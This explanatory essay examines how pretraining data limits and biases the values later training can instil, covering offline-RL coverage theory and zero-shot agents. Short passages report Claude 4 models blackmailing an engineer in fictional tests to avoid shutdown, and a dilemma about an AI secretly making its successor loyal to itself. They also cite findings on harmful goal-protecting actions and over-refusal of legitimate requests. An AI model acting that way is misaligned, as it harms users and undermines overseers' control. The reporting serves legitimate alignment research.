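# How pretraining data limits and biases the values a model can later be trained to hold

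## Pretraining, later alignment, and three senses of a limit

Large language models learn in two broad phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text, most of it from the web, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Afterwards, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant and try to give it values, such as honesty or an unwillingness to help poison someone. Some robots and game-playing programs also copy recorded behavior first and acquire goals later.

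If nobody in the pretraining data ever behaves in a certain way, later training may be unable to produce that behavior. If much of the data shows cruelty or deceit, the finished model may lean towards them. Alignment research has mostly concentrated on later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out that this focus assumes pretraining leaves a "relatively neutral substrate", a capable predictor with no strong leanings of its own.

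### Policies, rewards and logs

A policy gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each situation s. A reward is a number that scores an action or its outcome. A log is a record of what someone did, and a log without rewards contains only pairs of situation and action. The simplest way to learn from such a log is behavior cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions likely. It minimizes the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, so clumsy and skillful actions count equally.

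He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, trained a robot hand this way. A person wearing a sensor glove steered the hand for some minutes while it played with a cube, with no target and no score. One network, the play policy, learned to imitate this play. It then ran the hand by itself for hours, which produced enough data to train a second network to predict what each motion does to the cube. The researchers introduced a goal only at the end. Given a requested orientation, the play policy proposed a batch of motions, the second network predicted their results, and a reward based on closeness to the request determined which motion was selected. On the real hand, undirected play happened to bring the cube within 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) of the target in 38.3% of trials, and selecting motions by reward raised that to 90.0%. The reward only selects among proposed motions, so the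 planner never uses a grip that the play policy doesn't propose.

He and colleagues also ran a comparison in simulation with an agent that learned from reward alone, without recordings. With the same budget of about 700,000 frames, it never got within 0.6 radians. After 344 million frames, roughly 490 times as many, it did about as well as the play-based system, and at the stricter tolerance of 0.4 radians it did better (86.7% against 72.7%).

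With text, the situation is everything written so far and the action is the next token. If a tenant asks on a forum how to get a deposit back, one reply might explain small-claims court and another might recommend forging a receipt. Pretraining makes both kinds of reply more likely, roughly in proportion to how often each appears in the data, and the loss has no term for which one is better.

### The stages of training

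Few developers publish a complete training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The figures below are for the version that reasons at length before answering, and they leave out a short training stage that lets the model take in more text at once.

| Stage | Data in Olmo 3 | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
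| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | The actual next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The actual next token |
| Imitation of example answers | About 2.25 million examples | The actual next token of the example answer |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | Which answer of the pair is better |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | A score for the model's own answer |

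Pretraining has no signal that marks good conduct, but people still choose the data. In one example of their quality weighting, Ettinger and colleagues throw out the bottom 40% of web text and repeat the top 5% seven times. They also raised the share of science and software pages. These filters select for quality rather than morality, so a well-written guide to fraud might pass.

Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents and produces the base model. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, and some researchers treat midtraining as a separate stage. In Olmo 3, about 6% of the midtraining tokens were instructions with answers, and about another 8% were worked reasoning. A base model has therefore often been trained on text resembling an assistant's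 responses before anyone trains it to be an assistant, which makes it harder to tell whether a value it later holds came from pretraining or later training.

Everything after this point is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This step uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as mainly eliciting and formatting abilities that the model already has. Values come in through the choice of examples. About 86,000 of Olmo 3's examples, just under 4%, concern safety. Olmo 3's example answers came largely from other companies' models and carried over those models' habits, so the team also removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

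Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The better answer may be chosen by a person or by a model trained to predict what people like. Olmo 3's developers instead treated a large model's answer as better and a much smaller model's answer as worse, so the pairs mostly taught competence. Developers of reasoning models and agents often skip this stage, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models.

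In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them. The checker might run a program against tests, compare an arithmetic answer with the known result, or ask another model for a grade. Training then maximizes the expected score, E[R(x)], where x is an answer generated by the model. In Olmo 3's version, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt earns the same score, the training code drops the whole group because no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from a prompt on which it always fails.

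### What counts as a value

A model can have the knowledge and capability to do something without the propensity to do it, just as a locksmith knows how locks fail and can open your front door but doesn't. A propensity is what a system tends to do, and values are propensities.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate the difference between capability and propensity with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15). An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both can make these mistakes even when their arithmetic is correct. More capability never lowers the chance of success, so a standard testing model gives that chance as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, θ the ability, b the difficulty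 and a the steepness. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), up to scaling. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between b₁ and b₂.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models access to dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from the tendency to behave safely.

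Experimenters measure values in three main ways, one of which is to pose dilemmas. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, use dilemmas that set one decent value against another. For example, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or keep the drug available to patients. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two options, and use many such choices to rank 16 values.

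Another is adherence to a written constitution, a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. The best-known is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. *SpecEval* (2025) tested adherence by having one model write prompts for each statement in a developer's published rules and another model grade the replies. Of the 16 models tested, a Claude model did best, averaging 84% on an earlier constitution. A model could learn what such a document says without learning to act on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Teaching Claude Why*, where they train on texts about the constitution.

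The oldest measure is refusal of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised to get past the model's training (jailbreaks). A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so developers also count refusals of harmless requests, as Anthropic does in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Even with both counts, refusal is a crude proxy for values. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a fair exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason people had no obligation to follow the rule, but this often didn't change whether they helped.

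Scores also depend on the format of the question. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same conflicts as a one-token choice, as an open question and as a task in a simulated mailbox. Asking for a tool call instead of free text raised the rate of harmful action, and making the model discover the conflict for itself lowered it. They split the rate into two factors, the share of runs that reach any decision and the share of those decisions that are harmful. In the simulated environments, the low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, which does not show that the model has good values. This is a reason for some caution about any experiment that changes the pretraining data and reports one number on one test.

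### Hard limits, cost limits and biases

"Pretraining limits later values" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A hard limit means that later training cannot reach the value. A practical limit means that later training can reach it, but only with far more data or compute. The simulated agent that needed 490 times the data to turn a cube ran into this kind of limit. A bias means that the model can learn the value but defaults to another, much as a British driver who has adapted to French roads may still drift to the left when the road is empty.

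We can roughly tell the three senses apart by the probability a language model gives a response. If that probability is one in a million, it takes a million samples, on average, for the response to appear once during reinforcement learning. If it is exactly zero, the response never appears, so there is nothing to reward. A bias can exist at ordinary probabilities. If a model answers honestly 30% of the time and flatters 70% of the time, training has plenty of honest answers to reward, but the model will probably still flatter in situations the training doesn't cover.

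All of this depends on the method of later training. If a model would never produce a certain response on its own, developers can still easily add that response to a set of example answers, provided that someone can write it. A claim about limits therefore has to specify the kind and amount of later training.

### The argument in four premises

The case that pretraining data constrains later values runs as follows.

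1. Pretraining reproduces the behavior in its data.
2. Later training mostly reweights what the pretrained model already produces.
3. So later training cannot reach values whose behavior is absent from the data.
4. Behavior that the data over-represents comes out favored.

The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts its data, so saying that pretraining reproduces the data nearly restates the loss. But the data depict both virtuous and dishonest people, and a base model can imitate either, so this does not determine how the model behaves when someone addresses it as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on in a given role its alignment prior. Only experiments can show whether this mix depends on the data as a whole or mainly on the part that discusses AI.

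*What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning as "a sculptor, not a source" because it reweights what the model can already produce. Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. This describes reinforcement learning better than it describes imitation, where the examples come from outside the model.

The argument depends most on the step to "cannot", which turns "mostly" into "never" and so allows no exceptions. This step also assumes that behavior missing from the data is missing from the model, although networks routinely produce sentences that nobody has written before. The main question is whether they recombine values as freely as words. Much also depends on coverage, meaning how much of the wanted behavior is present in the data or in the model's own output. Minder and colleagues hold a version of the pessimistic view, in which post-training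 assembles the assistant out of personas (consistent characters learned from text) and those personas constrain the result.

The claim about over-represented behavior requires only that a model default to that behavior, not that training be unable to change it. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude 4 models in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model acting through tools. They now believe that, without such examples, the model largely fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Misconduct rose further when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. More training reduced the bias they diagnosed.

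The last two premises have opposite implications for whether to delete harmful text. Minder and colleagues ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of pretraining data and found that 5.5% of the tokens were in documents it classified as harmful. If models favor behavior that is over-represented in their pretraining data, developers have a reason to delete these documents. But if later training can't teach behavior that is absent from that data, deletion is also risky, because the documents may contain many of the examples of people recognizing a harm and objecting to it.

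## What an agent can learn from a fixed log of past behavior

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose good actions using only a log of past behavior, without trying new actions. For example, a hospital might use old patient records to find a better treatment policy without experimenting on patients. Each entry in the log has four parts: the situation s, the action taken a, the reward r that followed and the next situation s′. A learner can do better than the people who produced the log by using the reward, which behavior cloning ignores.

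Language models differ from this setting in two ways. Pretraining text has no rewards, so the log must meet stricter requirements, but later training usually lets the model make live attempts, which loosens them. This section starts with the original setting, where the theorems are most precise, and then adds each difference.

### How well a log covers a policy

The state-action occupancy of a policy π, written d^π(s, a), is the share of time that an agent following π spends in situation s taking action a. The usual formula gives later steps less weight, through a discount factor γ below 1:

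d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Write μ(s, a) for the share of log entries with that situation and action. The concentrability coefficient of π is the largest ratio between the two:

C^π = max over all (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A log produced by π itself has a coefficient of 1. If π does something that never occurs in the log, the coefficient is infinite. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) mainly uses C\*, the coefficient of the best policy. The older theory used C, the maximum of C^π over all policies, which is finite only if the log covers everything that any policy could do. A log of one expert driver can have a C\* near 1 and an infinite C, because other policies could drive into a ditch and the expert never does.

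Suppose we have a log of 10,000 decisions by an office assistant, all made in the same situation, where it has noticed something odd in a company's accounts. It waited in 9,900 of them, asked someone first in 100, and never stopped and reported the problem. There is only one decision to make, so a policy that always takes one action has an occupancy of 1 on that action. The coefficient is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, for waiting, 1/0.01 = 100 for asking first, and infinite for stopping and reporting. Dividing the size of the log by the coefficient gives the number of usable entries, which is 9,900 for waiting, 100 for asking first, and zero for stopping and reporting.

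### Learning by pessimism

Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the log is the obvious method, but it can fail because a rare action can have a high average by luck. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. An inferior action that appears once in the log has a one-in-four chance of averaging 1, and if there are many such actions, at least one almost certainly will. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log of at least 500 entries, there are problems where the action this method chooses gives, on average, almost 0.3 less reward than the best action, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best action makes up more than 90% of the log.

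Pessimistic learning corrects for this in three steps.

1. Estimate the reward of each action by its average in the log, r̂(a), with 0 for an action that never occurs.
2. Subtract a penalty that grows as the data thins: b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / 2N(a)). Here A is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of times the action occurs and δ is the chance of error we accept. An action that never occurs gets a penalty of 1, the whole range of the reward.
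3. Choose the action with the highest r̂(a) − b(a).

The penalty is roughly the amount by which luck could have inflated the average, so the true reward very probably exceeds what remains. If waiting earned 0.50 on average and asking first earned 0.80, the calculation for the office log (with δ = 1/10,000) looks like this:

| Action | Entries | C^π | Average reward | Penalty | Average minus penalty |
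|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9,900 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Ask first | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Stop and report | 0 | infinite | 0 (by default) | 1 | −1 |

The learner asks first, although 99% of the log consists of waiting. If asking first had averaged 0.70, the learner would have waited, because the penalty would have brought asking first just below waiting's score of 0.48. In this log, the rare behavior must average about 0.21 more than the common one for the learner to choose it.

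Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the best action is at most about √(C\*/N), where N is the size of the log, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is 0.1 if asking first is best and 0.01 if waiting is best. When C\* is 2 or more, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The constants matter in practice, because a version of the guarantee that includes them gives a bound of 0.66 for this example, which is weak on a scale from 0 to 1.

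When decisions come in sequence, the learner works backwards from later situations to earlier ones and subtracts the penalty at every step:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ × (average estimated value of the next situation)

A common action that leads to situations the log rarely contains then gets a low score too. With S situations the bound becomes √(S·C\* / ((1 − γ)⁵N)), so poor coverage still multiplies the amount of data needed. The guarantee also holds against any policy the log covers, so if the best behavior is missing, a pessimistic learner with enough entries still comes close to the best behavior that is present.

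The penalty can sometimes shape the result more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control a simulated hopping robot from logs in which they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards' negatives. The resulting policies often beat behavior cloning, and some beat policies trained on the true reward. They argue that such logs favor good behavior because recordings of failures tend to be cut short, so an agent that avoids unfamiliar situations also avoids falling over. They warn that a log can also favor bad behavior, in which case even the right reward will not produce the right behavior. Wider coverage raises the best result possible with a correct reward, but it also makes the learner more sensitive to a wrong one. The log's influence is a bias in the previous section's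 sense, and a strong one, because it can persist even when the reward is completely reversed.

### Two worlds that produce the same log

Suppose two worlds differ only in the reward for "stop and report". In world A the reward is 1, because someone corrects the accounts. In world B it is 0, because the alarm is false and the payroll is late. In both worlds, the reward is 0.50 for waiting and 0.80 for asking first.

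Nobody in the log ever stopped and reported, so any given log is equally likely in both worlds. A learner is a rule that turns a log into a policy, so the same log gives the same policy in both worlds. Let p be the probability that this policy stops and reports, and suppose it asks first the rest of the time, since waiting would only lower its score. Its loss compared with the best action is 0.2(1 − p) in world A and 0.8p in world B. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 0.2, where both are 0.16. No learner can guarantee a smaller loss in both worlds, even with ten billion more entries, if those entries contain only waiting and asking.

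In *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) prove a version of this for sequential decisions. For any target accuracy ε up to 1/20, they construct two environments and a log consistent with both. Every learner restricted to that log falls short of the best policy in at least one of the environments by an amount of order √ε, which is well above the target.

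The argument assumes that the learner has no other reason to think one world more likely than another. If it knew that reward increases linearly with an action's caution, the two actions in the log would determine the line, and so the value of the third. Text can also provide such a reason, because documents describe actions as well as demonstrating them. A newspaper story about what happened after an accountant reported a fraud is evidence about which world we live in, even if no assistant in the data ever reports anything. For a language model, the strict limit therefore applies only to behavior that the data neither demonstrates nor describes, and that the model cannot infer from anything related.

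However, inference from related cases becomes less reliable over long sequences. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, considers a log that covers every relevant feature of situations and actions, though not every situation and action. Such coverage is typically enough for ordinary prediction problems, but learning from the log over H steps with d features can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, or about ten billion for 20 features and 10 steps. The log never records the long-run value of an action, so the learner has to base each estimate on its own estimates for later steps, and errors in those carry over into the earlier ones.

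A pessimistic learner in effect assumes world B. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether that is a good default. They use a slot machine with two arms and a log that covers only one arm, which pays off half the time. If the penalty on the unfamiliar arm is large enough, a pessimistic learner stays on the familiar one whatever the other pays. They instead train an agent across many guesses about the unseen arm. At test time, the agent tries that arm briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses a little reward if the unseen arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. On 33 benchmark datasets, the full method roughly matched the leading pessimistic ones, and it set new records on seven. But the agent has to try the unseen action to learn about it, which is harmless with a slot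 machine and may not be with an action that can't be undone.

An agent can learn a good policy from a log without being able to verify from the log alone that the policy is good. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano give the example of a log with many samples of the best action and none of the others. A pessimistic algorithm picks the best action, but guaranteeing that this choice is within ε of optimal requires on the order of 1/ε² new samples of every other action.

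### When the reward comes after the log

Pretraining requires broader coverage from the log because people wrote the text before any developer had chosen the values. A log used with a known reward only has to cover the optimal policy under that reward. If the reward is chosen later, the log has to cover every policy that might turn out to be optimal, so the relevant coefficient is the maximum over all of those policies. The office log would be enough for a developer who later decides to reward consultation, but not for one who decides to reward reporting, because the coefficient is then infinite.

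The two-worlds argument needs one change if a later reward scores outcomes, for example by giving 1 if somebody corrects the accounts. The log doesn't show where the action leads, so the report might reach an auditor in one world and an unread mailbox in the other. This gap doesn't matter if the developer can judge the action itself, whatever its consequences. Developers can often do this with language models, since a grader can read a response and score it. The remaining difficulty is getting the model to produce the response at all.

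An agent that can explore before it learns the reward can build a log with the necessary coverage. In the method from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent assigns a reward of 1 to reaching a given situation, then learns a policy that gets there and takes random actions on arrival. It repeats this for each situation and builds the log by running policies picked at random from the resulting set. Developers can then choose any number of reward functions and compute a near-optimal policy for each without collecting more data.

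According to Steier's (2026) survey of the field, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, this requires S times as much data in the simplest setting, where S is the number of situations. But *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, not knowing the reward makes the problem no harder in the worst case. Both results require a learner that chooses what data to collect. Steier contrasts the coverage an agent gathers for itself in advance with the coverage it inherits from whoever produced the log. Web text provides inherited coverage, and the people who wrote it were not trying to cover every situation that might matter to a future reward. The same is true of most recordings used for agents pretrained without a reward, which the next section discusses.

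### Why full coverage can still fail

Even a log broad enough to cover every policy does not guarantee that an agent can learn a good policy from a manageable number of samples. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves this, confirming a conjecture from 2019. In the proof, the log has a concentrability coefficient of at most 16 for all policies, and the learner is given two candidate value functions, one of which is the true one. The learner still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations, which can be arbitrarily large.

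Leaving out discounting, the construction can be pictured as a building with two doors. Door 1 gives a certain reward of 3/8. Door 2 leads to one of many open rooms, chosen at random, and each open room leads either to a reward of 1 or to nothing. The building also has sealed rooms that no policy can reach, each leading either to a place called Z or to nothing. The log samples open and sealed rooms alike, without labels, and records where each one led, but it never records the reward at Z.

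| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are open | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that an open room leads to the prize | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a sealed room leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Room outcomes in the log: prize, Z, nothing | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |

Door 2 is worth 1/4 in world 1 and 1/2 in world 2, so the right door differs between the two worlds, but the overall frequencies in the log are the same. A learner can tell the worlds apart only by seeing the same room more than once. A room that has led to the prize will do so again a quarter of the time in world 1 and half the time in world 2. The log also records which rooms door 2 opens onto, but that helps only if those rooms turn up again elsewhere. In a large enough building, rooms repeat too rarely for the learner to tell which world it is in.

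Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage because it comes from log entries about situations that no policy can reach. The problem remains even when real policies generate the log. They prove that the number of samples needed in that case must grow either with the number of situations, or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the length of the task.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that web text resembles them. Some conditions are also known to remove the barrier. One is Bellman completeness, a stronger condition on the function class, which requires that for every candidate value function in the set, the set also contains the function you get by looking one step ahead and scoring the result with that candidate. Another is a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result. Writing a single response is deterministic, since the next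 situation is the old text plus the chosen token. The barrier is therefore more relevant to agents that deal with people, tools or physical objects.

Bellman completeness makes learning feasible when the log covers all policies, but *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that it is not enough when the log covers only the best policy. In the paper's example, there are only four candidate value functions, yet the amount of data needed still grows with the number of situations unless the best action is better than the second best by a clear margin. A learner can therefore narrow the true value function down to a few candidates and still not know which policy is safe to deploy. A penalty for departing from a reference policy can also make the decision tractable, provided the learner can estimate the values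 well.

### What live attempts change

So far we have assumed that the assistant can learn only from the log. If it can also act, it can tell world A from world B by trying once to stop and report.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard an environment is to explore by its coverability. This is the smallest concentrability coefficient, over all policies, that any log of that environment could have:

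C_cov = min over μ of max over π of C^π

In the office example, the ideal log would contain each action a third of the time, which gives a coverability of 3 even though the actual log's coefficient is infinite. Xie and colleagues prove that a learner can benefit from low coverability without seeing the ideal log. Over T episodes of H steps each, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most about H√(C_cov·T), ignoring logarithms, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof requires Bellman completeness. The algorithm keeps every value function that fits the evidence and acts on the one that predicts the highest return. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it makes sense because a mistake now produces new evidence.

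Coverability also equals a sum that is easier to compute. For each situation and action at a given step, take the highest probability with which any policy can reach it, add these up, and use the step with the largest total. With text this is discouraging at first. Every partial sentence is its own situation, and some policy writes it with certainty, so the sum counts sentences. A vocabulary of 1,000 words and a length of ten gives 10³⁰. But if many situations are surface variants of a few underlying states, C_cov is at most the number of underlying states times the number of actions. Live learning is therefore feasible to the extent that situations share structure. (For language models, theorists also use a more forgiving measure, the coverage profile, which a later section explains.)

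Most practical training starts with a log and then adds live attempts. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano define an offline-to-online concentrability coefficient for this case, which measures how well the log and T further episodes together cover the policies worth considering. Their general formula is for environments with linear structure. For a single decision, and counting only policies that always take the same action, it reduces to a requirement on each action:

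N(a) + T(a) ≥ β / max(gap(a)², ε²)

N(a) is the number of entries in the log, T(a) the number of new attempts, and gap(a) the amount by which the action falls short of the best one. The factor β collects constants and logarithms. Bad actions need few samples because their inferiority shows quickly. With an accuracy of ε = 0.1, and β set to 1 for illustration, the office example works out as follows:

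| | Samples needed: wait, ask, report | New attempts with the log | Attempts without the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A (reporting earns 1) | 4, 25, 100 | 100 | 129 |
| World B (reporting earns 0) | 12, 100, 2 | 2 | 114 |

The log saves nearly all the live attempts in world B, where it contains the best behavior, and less than a quarter of them in world A, where the best behavior is missing. World A needs 100 attempts rather than one because the formula allows for noisy rewards. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least as many live episodes as their coefficient implies, and they give an algorithm that comes close to that minimum. In their pair of environments, where the log alone fails, live learning alone takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, and combining it with the log takes at most about 1/ε^1.6. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is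 10,000 episodes against about 1,600.

Both algorithms deliberately choose what to try. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm focuses on whatever might still matter but has little coverage in the log. Reinforcement learning on language models usually samples its attempts from the model itself, so the behavior that was rarest in pretraining tends to be tried least, even though it most needs trials.

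## Agents pretrained on logs without rewards

A behavioral foundation model is an agent that learns from a log without rewards and receives its task afterwards. It learns a family of policies indexed by a vector z, which typically has a few hundred entries. When someone supplies a reward, a short calculation turns it into a z, and the agent runs the policy with that index. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent does no further training between receiving the task and attempting it.

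Like a language model, an agent pretrained on logs without rewards learns from data before it is given a goal. It is also simple enough that we can see exactly where it fails to learn that goal.

### From a reward to a policy

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, set out the usual recipe:

1. Learn state features. A neural network φ turns each situation s into d numbers, φ(s), which might record things like height or speed.
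2. Let every z stand for a reward, r_z(s) = φ(s)·z, which is the sum of the features weighted by the entries of z.
3. For each z, learn how its policy π_z accumulates features over time, starting with action a in situation s: ψ(s, a, z) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]. These totals have the name successor features. Alongside this, train π_z to choose the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z, which is the expected long-run reward.
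4. When a real reward r arrives, apply it to a sample of logged states and find the z that minimizes Σᵢ (r(sᵢ) − φ(sᵢ)·z)².
5. Run π_z.

The first three steps finish before anyone specifies a task. The fourth is ordinary linear regression, for which Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, use at most 10,000 labeled states. π_z is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and training has gone perfectly, but in practice either condition can fail.

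### When the features cannot express the reward

Suppose a delivery robot has just two features: speed (1 at full speed, 0 at a crawl) and distance to the goal (1 if far, 0 if near). Its developers later want it to reach the goal without startling bystanders. They subtract 1 from its reward when it is far from the goal, and another 1 when it moves at full speed beside a person. In the labeled states, speed, distance and the presence of a person vary independently, and each takes either value half the time.

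The distance part of the reward fits exactly. For the startling part, with z₁ as the weight on speed and z₂ as the weight on distance, the least-squares equations are

½z₁ + ¼z₂ = −¼

¼z₁ + ½z₂ = −⅛

and the solution is z₁ = −½, z₂ = 0. Adding the distance part gives z = (−½, −1), so the robot now pays half a point for full speed wherever it is.

| | Intended penalty for full speed | Fitted penalty, if half the labeled states have a person nearby | Fitted penalty, if 1% do |
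|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Person nearby | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The robot is too timid in an empty corridor and too careless in a crowded one. More labels of the same kind don't help, and if people are rare in the labeled states, the request has almost no effect on the robot's behavior. The robot needs a feature for "full speed beside a person", because a weighted sum of separate features for speed and "person nearby" can penalize each one but not the combination.

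*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the reward is orthogonal to the features and the fitted z is zero. This happens to the delivery robot if the developers give +1 for full speed with nobody near and −1 for full speed beside a person. The two rewards cancel in the regression, so the robot receives no instruction.

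A lot therefore depends on how the network learns its features. In RLDP, a method from Jajoo and colleagues, the network learns to predict the next state's features from the current features and the action. On its own, this objective made the features of different states more and more alike, which shrinks the set of rewards they can express, so the researchers added a term that keeps them distinct. With 512 features, the agents averaged 586 out of 1,000 over 16 simulated tasks, against 170 for agents with an untrained feature network. But neither the prediction objective nor the added term refers to anything people might later care about. If bystanders have no effect on where the robot ends up, a network could predict the robot's movements well and still leave bystanders out of its features.

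This limit comes from freezing the features before the reward is available. It does not apply when later training changes the whole network, as post-training of language models usually does.

### When the log does not cover the policy

Even if the developers add the missing feature, so that z can represent the request exactly, the robot still has to predict what happens after it brakes beside a person. If the log contains no examples of this, its successor features for braking there are extrapolated, and the considerate policy has an infinite concentrability coefficient.

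Value estimates for actions missing from the log tend to be too high, because training favors whichever actions the network happens to overestimate. Jeen and colleagues measured this in a simulated maze, where predicted values rose as the log became smaller and less varied, while the resulting policies scored poorly. They correct for this by training the network to give lower values to actions missing from the log, and they do so for every task vector z because the task is not yet known during pretraining.

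In another test, the researchers deleted every leftward action from a maze log and trained agents to reach each of two goals. The remaining moves were enough to reach both. Agents trained with the standard method, forward-backward representations, reached neither goal because the method overvalued actions missing from the log. Agents trained with the pessimistic version reached both. But if a goal had required going left, the pessimistic version would have steered the agent away from the only route.

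### Exploratory logs and expert logs

Experiments on these models measure task reward, such as how fast a simulated cheetah runs. They can show how behavior missing from the logs affects later training toward a goal, but they do not measure values such as honesty or consideration for others.

Most of them use exploratory logs, which come from agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. Logs from working controllers are narrower, since a controller that does its job rarely tries anything else. Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes real-world datasets as "small and homogeneous" and treats this as one of three main obstacles to using such agents outside simulation.

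Jajoo and colleagues tested both exploratory and narrow logs. The narrow logs came from partly trained agents pursuing a single task, sometimes with expert demonstrations mixed in. The table below shows the average score across tasks for three ways of learning the features. Scores on the exploratory logs are out of 1,000, while 100 on the narrow logs is roughly an expert's score, so scores can be compared only within a column.

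| Features learned by | Exploratory log | Partly trained agent | Partly trained agent plus expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward representations | 576 | 42 | 56 |
| Proto successor measures | 580 | 44 | 48 |
| RLDP | 586 | 59 | 89 |

The choice of method hardly matters on the exploratory log but matters a lot on the narrow logs, even though every agent trained on the narrow logs also had an incentive to imitate them. The first two methods learn features by estimating where various policies would lead, which involves guesses about unlogged actions. RLDP learns features only from the results of logged actions.

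Adding expert demonstrations raised all three averages, but the agents were tested on the same reward the expert had been pursuing. The comparison therefore doesn't show how useful an expert's log is for a goal the expert never had, which is closer to what a developer faces when adding values later. Jeen and colleagues also test narrow logs on the task that produced them.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, do separate new rewards from new behavior. They trained a simulated walker in 10,000 variations of its body and the ground. The only task reward was for walking forwards, but the agent also explored and learned a family of policies without rewards. They then rewarded it for walking backwards or crouching. A conventional agent trained only on the walking reward failed to follow the new rewards. Fitting z worked,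 and performance kept improving over many more episodes than the agent had experienced in any one training trial.

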